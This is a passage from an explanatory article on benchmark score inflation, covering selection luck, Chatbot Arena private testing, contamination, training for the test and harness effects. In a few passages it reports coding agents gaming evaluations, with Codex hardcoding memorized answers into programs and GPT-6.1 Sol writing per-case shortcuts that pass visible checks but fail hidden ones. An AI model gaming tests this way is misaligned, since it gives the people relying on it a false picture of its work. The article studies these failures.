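The two largest adjustments, 3.86 and 3.07 points, were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The number of entries scoring close to the leader also matters. Tau2 Telecom has only 114 tasks, but its leader was so far ahead that luck had little influence on who came first.

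To form the tiers, RULER records how often each system takes each rank in the simulated rankings, and gives each system a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its results. Systems belong to the same tier if their ranges share at least one rank. In the February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the simulated rankings, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%.

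The leading tier has 13 systems at the 80% level. It would have 24 at the more usual 95% and 29 at 99%. Systems in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, since a larger benchmark might separate them.

In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This comparison is rough, because the estimate applies to the leaders in the later snapshot, and luck had inflated each earlier record as well. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks. If two systems get different results on 10% of the 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a lead of four tasks is weak evidence that the new system is better.

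Xu and colleagues tested the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, 200 times. They ranked the systems on one half and scored the winner on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. Halving the number of tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large as on the full benchmark. In a simulation with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21.

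These averages don't show how far off any single leader's score may be. In the same simulation, the root-mean-square error of the winning score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. RULER removes most of the bias but can't remove the chance variation from having only 500 tasks.

The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the set of competing systems is fixed. Systems' results on the same task can be correlated to any degree. The proof also assumes that the systems fall into tiers of exactly equal quality with clear gaps between them, which Xu and colleagues describe as an idealization.

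The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, so they may not be independent. In a robustness check, Xu and colleagues got an adjustment of 1.12 points when they resampled individual tasks, 1.20 when they kept the mix of projects roughly fixed, and 1.16 when they allowed tasks from the same project to be correlated. All three are somewhat above the headline figure of 0.90, but the grouping of tasks made little difference. Grouping could matter more on other benchmarks, including Tau2 Telecom.

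RULER corrects only for luck in the ranking. If a developer has adapted a system to the tasks, trained on them, or submitted only its best version, the adjusted score will still be too high.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often the higher-scoring one will win. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the decided votes, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

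New votes arrive all the time, so developers can't memorize a fixed set of questions, but they can still use the scores to choose which version of a model to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names and published the score of only one. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

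To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. A company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

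Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their detailed account.

LMArena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. By its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the researchers' simulation mixed real differences in quality between versions with chance differences caused by too few votes. Identifying the best version is part of a benchmark's purpose, so only the chance differences are an error.

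The earlier formula supports LMArena's position on how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes, an Arena score has a standard error of at least about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. A gain of 100 points would require real differences between the versions. Luck matters more with fewer votes. The margins of error in Cohere's experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high.

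Even when fresh votes show that an improvement is real and not luck, the comparison may still be unfair. A rival that submits one version is at a disadvantage against a company that chooses among 27, much as an undertuned baseline is against a well-tuned model. But a lead gained by tuning to the taste of Arena voters may be of little use to someone who wants a model for other work. The programmer Simon Willison criticized LMArena's first reply for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best.

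Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the Arena that was customized to appeal to human voters, according to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The Arena then added the version that Meta had released for download.

Companies also receive users' requests from the Arena and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 requests resembling those in the Arena. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena objected that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

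The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* later did so. The promise suggests that the earlier rules had left this unclear. Private testing has become common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with just over 400 public models.

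The rules have since changed in some of the ways Singh and colleagues wanted. LMArena, now called Arena, keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes. In its reply to the paper, LMArena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, but only for companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The 2026 rules apply to every model tested anonymously before release, but they don't specify how many new votes are enough.

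The label helps most if the final score uses only the new votes, because the company could not have used them to choose the model. If Arena combines old and new votes, the inflation shrinks more slowly. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, an inflation of 14 points would only have fallen to about 9.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit private versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. The 2026 rules include neither change. Developers may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for, they receive the results privately, and they can withdraw a version before its test is complete. Readers therefore can't tell how many versions a company tested before choosing one to publish, but they can allow for a bad case. If a company chose the best of 50 versions, luck in that choice alone could explain a lead of about 14 points after 3,000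 votes, or about 25 points after 1,000, the minimum that Arena requires.

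## Finding out why a test score is lower

Suppose a company's best prompt scores 68% on the development set and 56% on the test set. Selection luck probably explains part of the 12-point gap, but other causes can produce the same drop, and they call for different responses. If the prompt just got lucky on the development set, the company should trust the test score. If the test software cut off long answers, the company should fix the software and rerun the test.

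| Cause | What it predicts | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection luck | The winner falls on new cases from the same source, while randomly chosen candidates hold steady | Winner against random candidates, on old and new cases |
| Adaptive overfitting | Systems fall most if their builders relied most on the old scores | Heavily tuned systems against systems built without those scores |
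| Contamination | Models that could have seen the old cases fall on newly written ones | Old against new cases, with a model whose training data predates the benchmark as a control |
| Training for a format | The lead shrinks when the questions take another form, or when rivals get the same training | The same questions in two formats, or equal training for every model |
| Distribution shift | Most systems fall, usually in much the same order | New cases from the old source against cases from another source |
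| Faulty cases | Good systems fail the same cases, and experts judge some of the rejected answers correct | Expert review of the cases and the grading |
| Changed test software | The score changes although the system and the cases don't | Both programs, with the same system and cases |

Contamination and adaptive overfitting are easy to confuse because both make old cases look easier than new ones. *BAITBENCH* (2026) separates the routes by which test information reaches a system. Near-copies of test cases can enter the training data, or related cases can end up on both sides of a split. Repeated scoring on one holdout passes information through the evaluator, even if the training data is clean. A search of the training data can uncover contamination, while evidence of adaptive overfitting is more likely to be in the tuning log.

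### The checks in order

Each check changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed:

1. Rerun the frozen winner on the development cases with new random seeds, several times. The prompt, model and cases are the same, so a lower average means that the original run was lucky. Then repeat this with the test software. Any further change comes from the software.
2. Score the winner and a few randomly chosen candidates on new cases from the same source. Nobody picked the random candidates for their scores, so their average shows whether the new cases are harder. If the winner falls further than they do, the extra fall comes from selection luck or from fitting to the development cases.
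3. Compare the rankings as well as the levels. Harder cases usually lower every score and leave the order much as it was. If the most heavily tuned candidates lose their places, fitting is the more likely cause.
4. Score the same candidates on cases from a different source. Since step 2 has already measured the effect of new cases, the remaining fall reflects the change of source.
5. Have experts review cases from both sources to find out how much of that fall comes from faulty cases or grading.

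In an invented example, the company tuned twenty prompts on 200 letters from its home region. The test set has 1,000 letters from another region. For step 2, the company labels another 1,000 letters from the home region. It compares the winning prompt with five drawn at random from the other nineteen.

| Cases and software | Winner | Average of five others | Winner's fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development letters, original run | 68.0 | 62.0 | – |
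| Development letters, average of reruns | 66.5 | 62.0 | 1.5 |
| Development letters, test software | 64.5 | 60.0 | 2.0 |
| New home letters, test software | 60.5 | 59.0 | 4.0 |
| Letters from the other region, test software | 56.0 | 54.5 | 4.5 |

Luck in the original run accounts for 1.5 points of the drop, and the software accounts for 2. On the new home letters, the five other prompts fell by 1 point, so the development letters were slightly easier for all the prompts. The winner fell by 3 points more than the others. Its lead over them shrank from 6 points to 1.5, so about 4.5 points of the lead were luck. The earlier formula predicts 4.2 points for twenty equally good prompts that disagree on 20% of cases.

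All six prompts then scored 4.5 points lower on letters from the other region. Reviewers found that the grading wrongly rejected 2.5% of the winning prompt's answers on those letters, compared with 1% on new letters from the home region. The difference in grading errors therefore explains 1.5 points of the gap, and distribution shift explains the remaining 3.

These figures are approximate. With 1,000 letters from each region, the fall of 4.5 points has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points. The causes can also interact. If the software cuts off long answers and letters from the other region need longer answers, part of the software's effect will look like distribution shift.

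The example can't reveal contamination either. All the prompts use the same model, so if it had memorized the development letters, every prompt would score lower on new ones, and the development letters would just look easy. The company can rule out contamination only because the letters were private.

If someone wrote the later prompts after studying failures on the development cases, even randomly chosen prompts may contain advice tailored to those cases, so the original prompt is a better comparison. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compares an agent before and after tuning on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The prompt optimizer GEPA raised the agent's success rate on the tuning tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. When new tasks were added, the original agent scored 56.8% on the enlarged set and the tuned agent scored 54.5%.

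The original agent's score fell, which suggests that the new tasks were harder, but the tuned agent's score fell by 10.6 points more. The tuned agent's prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and the added text was organized as lessons from individual tasks. The scores are weak evidence, though. The percentages are consistent with 12 tasks at first and 22 later, each run twice. If so, the two agents' final scores differed by one run out of 44. The researchers also work for the company behind the rival optimizer that scored best.

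Reading the winning system's code can expose this kind of fitting before anyone collects new cases. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents three times each, having them write programs to identify Quran verses in speech transcripts. The agents could see the cases used to score them. OpenAI's Codex wrote 19 to 41 verse numbers directly into each program, largely as memorized answers, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote none. The memorized answers disappeared when the researchers added a held-out test set, but the researchers also made three other changes at the same time, such as hiding the expected answers from failure reports.

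### Making new cases like the old ones

Cases from the same source are easy to get if the builder set them aside at random before tuning began. Recreating them later is harder. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues than on the original test set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of that drop to how the replicators had selected the images.

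ImageNet's creators kept images that a convincing majority of annotators recognized as showing the named object. The share of annotators who pick an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues measured this frequency for candidate images from the photo site Flickr, using about ten annotators per image, and chose images whose frequencies matched those in ImageNet. Ten annotators give only a rough measurement, and the Flickr pool probably contained more unclear images than ImageNet did. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image.

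Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each of a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping any that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same results as two-headed coins would, but ten more flips of each would reveal the difference. This is the winner's curse again, but it comes from selecting test cases instead of systems.

They also give a simple model of the error. If n annotators rate each image, the new set behaves like a mixture in which a fraction n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution of selection frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The parameters α and β describe how clear the pool's images are. If both are 2, as in one of the paper's illustrations, ten annotators leave 29% of the new set effectively unfiltered, and forty leave 9%.

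Engstrom and colleagues measured the real error by showing images from both sets to new annotators, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the replicators had measured 71% and 73%. Correcting for this difference reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. The remaining 3.6 points have no established cause, though the stable rankings described earlier make adaptive overfitting unlikely.

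Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, rebuilt a test set to look for contamination. GSM8K is a collection of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the estimated number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways:

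- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People found the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, and so before GSM8K appeared, did about equally well on both sets. Models that old solve few such problems, however, so their scores had little room to differ.

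In tests from April to July 2024, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old set. The strongest models showed little or no drop, perhaps because they could solve the new problems even if they had seen the old ones in training. If a model's true score is 80%, its measured score on GSM1k alone has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model could easily be chance. The same pattern across a family of models is better evidence of a real difference.

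To test whether memorization caused the drops, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the old problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Several models didn't fit the pattern. The Llemma models, whose published training data included a few GSM8K problems, assigned the old text a high probability but showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability.

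The researchers suggest that some model developers trained on similar problems or picked checkpoints by their GSM8K scores. So GSM1k gives good evidence that some models were fitted to the old benchmark, but it doesn't show how much of that was due to contamination. It could also serve as a fresh test only temporarily, because the researchers promised to publish it by June 2025.

### Training for the test

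A builder can train a model on practice questions in the style of a benchmark without using any of the benchmark's actual cases. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this training on the test task. It can make one model look more capable than another when it has only been trained on more of these questions, though the paper doesn't treat this as misconduct.

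A search for copied cases can find reused or paraphrased problems, but it won't detect new multiple-choice questions that help a model practise the format, because they aren't copies of old ones. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 cases from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

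Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After that, they found no significant difference between the newer and older models.

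The extra training also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, the models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. Changes this large suggest that some models had been better prepared for the test than others.

A second experiment separated the effect of format from that of memorization. In two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the prompt usually doesn't include a list of options. The evaluator checks which of four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. Presenting the same questions as multiple choice produced a large lead. Removing the list of options from MMLU eliminated the newer models' lead on that benchmark.

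If the newer models had simply memorized the answers, they should have kept at least some of their lead in both formats. The result is strong evidence that practice with multiple-choice questions explained most of the MMLU lead. It is less informative about GSM8K, where the main evidence is that equal training removed the lead. Equal training shows which model is better after the same preparation, but a buyer who plans to use a model as supplied may care more about its original score.

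Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared models without a separate training set. They trained each model on one example with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's attempts. In published scores, specialized versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by an average of 27 points. After this preparation, the lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead.

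The "before" scores came from the original papers, so part of the 27 points may reflect differences in how those papers ran their tests. The method could also have fitted the models to the benchmark's questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of the questions in one benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same.

Builders can also train for a narrow set of instruction types. IFEval tests whether a model follows only 25 types of instruction, all of which a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, and the researchers concluded that most models strongly overfit the IFEval types.

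That 53.5-point gap doesn't measure overfitting alone. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult instructions, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and they report no check like those for GSM1k that the two sets are equally hard. One of their training experiments gives clearer evidence because it kept the types of instruction the same and changed only the numbers. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on different ranges consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's ranges, so some of what they learned was specific to the numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well or better.

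### When the measurement is at fault

Sometimes the test score is low because the test rejects correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check whether software repairs work. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs.

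The auditors found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests rejected working repairs that weren't written in a particular way. The auditors chose tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solves 80% of sound tasks but none of those 82 would score about 67% on the benchmark. If a team had tuned it on sound tasks of equal difficulty, its benchmark score would be about 13 points lower than its development score.

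The audit could miss tests that are too lenient. Systems will pass these tests with faulty repairs, so many of the affected tasks would never have entered a sample of o3's failures. A review of failures should therefore also include a random sample of successes.

Contamination makes the effect of faulty tests harder to predict. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that rejects every other correct repair, so the flawed tasks may reward memorization. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified had both design and contamination problems. OpenAI had encouraged people to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but after auditing that benchmark too, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

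Changing the test software can have an even larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness, which produced the lower score, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

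The choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a harness that retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

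Many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, measured with the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, measured in the Standard harness. That 92-point difference reflects both a better model and different software. In the Standard harness, Astra led by about 55 points, and switching Astra to the adapter added the other 37. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The adapter score is more accurate for someone who will use Astra with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, but comparing it with a rival's score is fair only if the rival was tested with comparable features.

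## How the gap changes with task difficulty

Harder tasks don't reliably have larger gaps between development and test scores, because the gap depends on what makes the task hard. If systems rarely succeed, selection bias is small in percentage points but large relative to the score. If the hidden cases are harder than the visible ones, the gap can be very large, but selection luck explains little of it. If each case takes so long that the builder can run only a few, selection luck can have a severe effect because the sample is small.

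### Tasks that systems rarely solve

The inflation formula contains p(1 − p), which is largest when the true score p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. For twenty equally good prompts with independent errors and 200 cases, the formula gives an inflation of 6.6 points at a true score of 50% and 2.9 points at 5% or 95%.

The table uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve.

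| True score | Expected best score | Inflation in points | Inflation as a share of the true score | Share of true errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1% | 3.1 | 61% | 3% |
| 50% | 56.6% | 6.6 | 13% | 13% |
| 95% | 97.6% | 2.6 | 3% | 53% |

At 5% accuracy, the exact inflation is slightly above the formula's 2.9 points. A prompt that solves ten of the 200 cases on average can solve twenty by chance, but it can't fall more than ten below its average. At 95%, the exact inflation is below the formula's value because a prompt that averages 190 can't rise more than ten above its average.

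A builder whose prompts each solve 5% of a set of hard problems will therefore see the best one solve about 8%. That is a 61% relative increase in the reported success rate, although nothing has improved. If the company that answers letters picks a prompt with a true score of 95%, it will see a score of 97.6%. It would then expect about 24 bad replies per thousand letters but get 50, so an inflation of only 2.6 points hides more than half of the errors.

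Real differences between prompts also tend to shrink when success is rare. Suppose a better prompt multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on easy and hard tasks. A prompt that raises a score from 50% to 52% would then raise a 5% score to only about 5.4%. In the earlier example, the true scores of twenty prompts had a standard deviation of 2 points around 50%, and 24% of the winner's lead over the average prompt was real. If the true scores were around 5% instead, about 6% of the lead would be real, and the builder would need about 1,000 cases instead of 200 to bring that share back to 24%.

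These calculations assume that every case is equally hard. On a real benchmark, a low score often means that the model fails many cases under any prompt, and those cases can't make one prompt score higher than another by chance. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of a language model debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and used an optimizer to rewrite their instructions. Of 120 held-out items, 49 stayed wrong under every set of instructions, so at most 71 items could affect the choice between sets.

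If each of twenty prompts has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 cases, the best prompt's score will be about 14.8 points too high. Adding 160 cases that no prompt can solve makes the benchmark much harder, with a true score of 10%, and reduces the inflation to 3.0 points. The inflation falls because the winner has the same number of lucky successes, now divided by 200 cases instead of 40. As a share of the true score, the inflation is 30% on both benchmarks.

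### Easier and harder benchmarks in prompt tuning

Experiments on prompt tuning seem at first to support the idea that harder tasks have larger gaps. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models in up to three rounds. They recorded which questions changed from wrong to right or right to wrong.

Validation scores overstated the improvement more on the harder benchmarks. On MMLU, where the smaller models started with average test scores of 75% and 81%, ten runs produced an edited prompt, with an average gain of 2.9 points on the validation questions and 2.6 on the test questions, a difference of 0.3 points. On four harder benchmarks, where starting scores were between 40% and 71%, seven runs gained an average of 15.0 points on the validation questions and 8.9 on the test questions, a difference of 6.1 points.

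The individual results on the four harder benchmarks don't follow this pattern.

| Benchmark | Model | Test score before tuning | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | GPT-4o-mini | 40.5 | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.9 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| PUPA (removing private details) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| PUPA | GPT-4o-mini | 55.3 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
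| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.3 | 6.2 | −3.3 |
| Hearsay (a rule of evidence) | GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 12.0 | −2.0 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4 | 20.0 | 2.0 |

The largest overstatements, 14 and 18 points, were on Hearsay, which had the highest starting score of the four tasks. IFBench and PUPA had the lowest starting scores, except in one PUPA run, and their validation and test gains were about equal on average.

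The results for individual questions suggest that chance is a better explanation for the gap on Hearsay. With GPT-4o-mini, the new prompt corrected eight of the 49 test answers and made nine others wrong, so the two prompts' results differed on 35% of the questions. If they differed as often on the 25 validation questions, the measured difference had a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the validation gain itself. On MMLU, the results differed on only 6% to 14% of the test questions, so chance could affect the measured difference less.

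The comparison with MMLU has other problems. The validation sets had only 14 to 32 questions, and from the second round onwards GPT-5 saw how each edit had affected results on them. The program kept the last prompt it wrote, instead of the one with the best validation score, in six of the ten MMLU runs but only two of the seven others. In those eight runs, the final choice couldn't favor a lucky prompt. If the prompts disagreed as often in validation as on the test, the average overstatement of 6.1 points has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The study is good evidence that validation gains on small sets are unreliable, but weak evidence about how the gap changes with difficulty.

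*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compares HotpotQA and MATH-500, two benchmarks with similar starting scores. HotpotQA questions require facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems. The comparison uses SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a page of instructions and accepts an edit only if it improves the score on a selection set. Each search tried 20 edits. HotpotQA had 100 selection questions and 500 separate test questions, while MATH-500 had 50 and 250.

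| Model | Benchmark | Test score before tuning | Gain on selection cases | Gain on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA | 81.5 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA | 82.2 | 15.6 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500 | 85.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 | 82.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

All four starting scores are within 4 points of each other, but the gain was overstated by anything from 2.4 to 18.8 points.

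The most extreme case is the second row, where an apparent gain of 15.6 points became a loss of 3.2. The apparent gain seems to come from a low starting score on the selection set rather than the winner's curse. Qwen started at 62.0 on the selection set and 82.2 on the test set. With the final instructions, it scored 77.6 and 78.9, so the final selection score was not inflated. Both sets came from the same shuffled collection, and the 20-point difference between the starting scores is more than five standard errors, so something other than the draw of questions probably lowered the starting selection score, such as failed requests or a difference in how the optimizer ran the model.

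The run therefore illustrates a problem with measuring the baseline more than it measures selection luck. An earlier run with the same setup produced different instructions, which lost only 0.3 points on the test. Under the accepted edit in the DeepSeek run, the model had to include qualifiers in its answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". Qualifiers may have helped on a few selection questions, but longer answers usually score worse on HotpotQA.

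Two DeepSeek searches on MATH-500 used the same benchmark and model, so task difficulty can't explain why their gains held up differently on the test problems. SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 problems, and GEPA fully scored three prompts on 100 problems. The reported gain was 6.0 points for each, but on the test problems SkillOpt's gain was 0.4 points and GEPA's was 4.4. Giummarra and colleagues simulated both searches on the assumption that no candidate was really better. Luck alone gave SkillOpt's search a median gain of 6.2 points, while GEPA's exceeded 4.9 points only 5% of the time. The two optimizers also used different scoring rules and produced different kinds of instructions, but the result is what the formulas predict from the numbers of candidates and cases.

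Harder problems can also leave more room for real improvement. When GEPA tuned Qwen on MATH-500, the test score rose from 74% to 87% on the 139 problems classed as difficult and stayed at 94% on the 65 easy ones. The researchers treat this breakdown as exploratory, but it suggests that some large development gains on hard tasks come from real improvements to the prompt. In the MMLU-Pro experiments of Zhang and colleagues, luck contributed similar amounts in mathematics and law, between 0.7 and 0.9 points.

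A direct test of difficulty would change only how hard the cases are and keep their number fixed. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) comes close, with 30 training and 50 test problems on each of two benchmarks. On logic puzzles, the original prompt scored 79.2% on the test problems, and GEPA's prompts averaged the same. On harder arithmetic problems, the original prompt scored 62.4%, and GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0%.

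This difference is large and in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. The original prompt solved about 33% of the arithmetic training problems and 62% of the test problems, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, or the program may have scored them differently. The paper also reports no development-test gap for the winning prompts, so the loss of 28.4 points shows only that tuning made the prompt worse.

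### Hidden cases that demand more

Much larger gaps appear when the finished system faces demands that the visible cases didn't reveal. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks from the company Mercor. An agent has 4 to 18 hours to complete a task such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. It receives examples or tests to guide its work, and the researchers then score the finished work on hidden cases. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what is attainable.

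Fourteen models tried each task eight times. On 21 tasks, the researchers could apply the same scoring rule to the visible and hidden cases. The finished work scored an average of 17.6 points higher on the visible ones.

The table groups the tasks by how the visible cases relate to the hidden ones. The last column shows how much the hidden score rises if a builder picks the attempt with the best development score instead of a random one.

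| Visible cases | Tasks | Average hidden score | Average gap | Gain from choosing by development score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the hidden cases | 9 | 25 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 30 | 20.9 | 6.6 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 25 | 23.8 | 6.3 |

The tasks in the top and bottom rows were equally hard, judged by the hidden scores, but the gap was more than twice as large in the bottom row, where the cases differed by design. Two tasks in that row had gaps of 67 and 70 points. The first required a method for detecting faults in machines the agent had never seen. Every attempt scored 100% on the visible machines, but the average on the hidden machines was 33%. The second required filling in satellite images of new regions. Without these two tasks, the average gap in the bottom row is 9.0 points.

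The average gap for cases drawn the same way also depends heavily on two of the nine tasks. The gap was 25 points on a task to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python programming language, and 54 points on a task to compress a record of database changes. The other seven tasks had an average gap of 2.2 points, and on five of them the gap was at most 3.1 points.

An analysis of one model's failures on each of these two tasks shows how such gaps arise. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of making the MicroPython interpreter faster in general. On the database task, Claude Opus 5.5 tested only patterns its compression rules already handled, not larger, unfamiliar workloads. Even when visible cases come from the same source as the hidden ones, they can be too few to include every kind of difficulty.

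Selection luck explains little of the 17.6-point gap. The average includes all eight attempts, not just the best one. Each agent tested changes on the visible cases during its run, so the gap still includes some luck from those choices. But the agents also searched for hours on the five tasks with gaps of at most 3.1 points. The failures were often too complete to be bad luck. Of 896 attempts at software tasks, 134 passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden cases.

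On a concrete building design task, Cole and colleagues checked whether the hidden cases were harder by scoring the best-known designs on the development and hidden sets. A gap in those designs' scores can't come from the agents' tuning. The gap for six models was 10.7 points larger than the gap for the best-known designs, although the task's average gap across all 14 models was 3.1. About half of the excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The raw gap can therefore be small despite some fitting if the hidden cases are easier.

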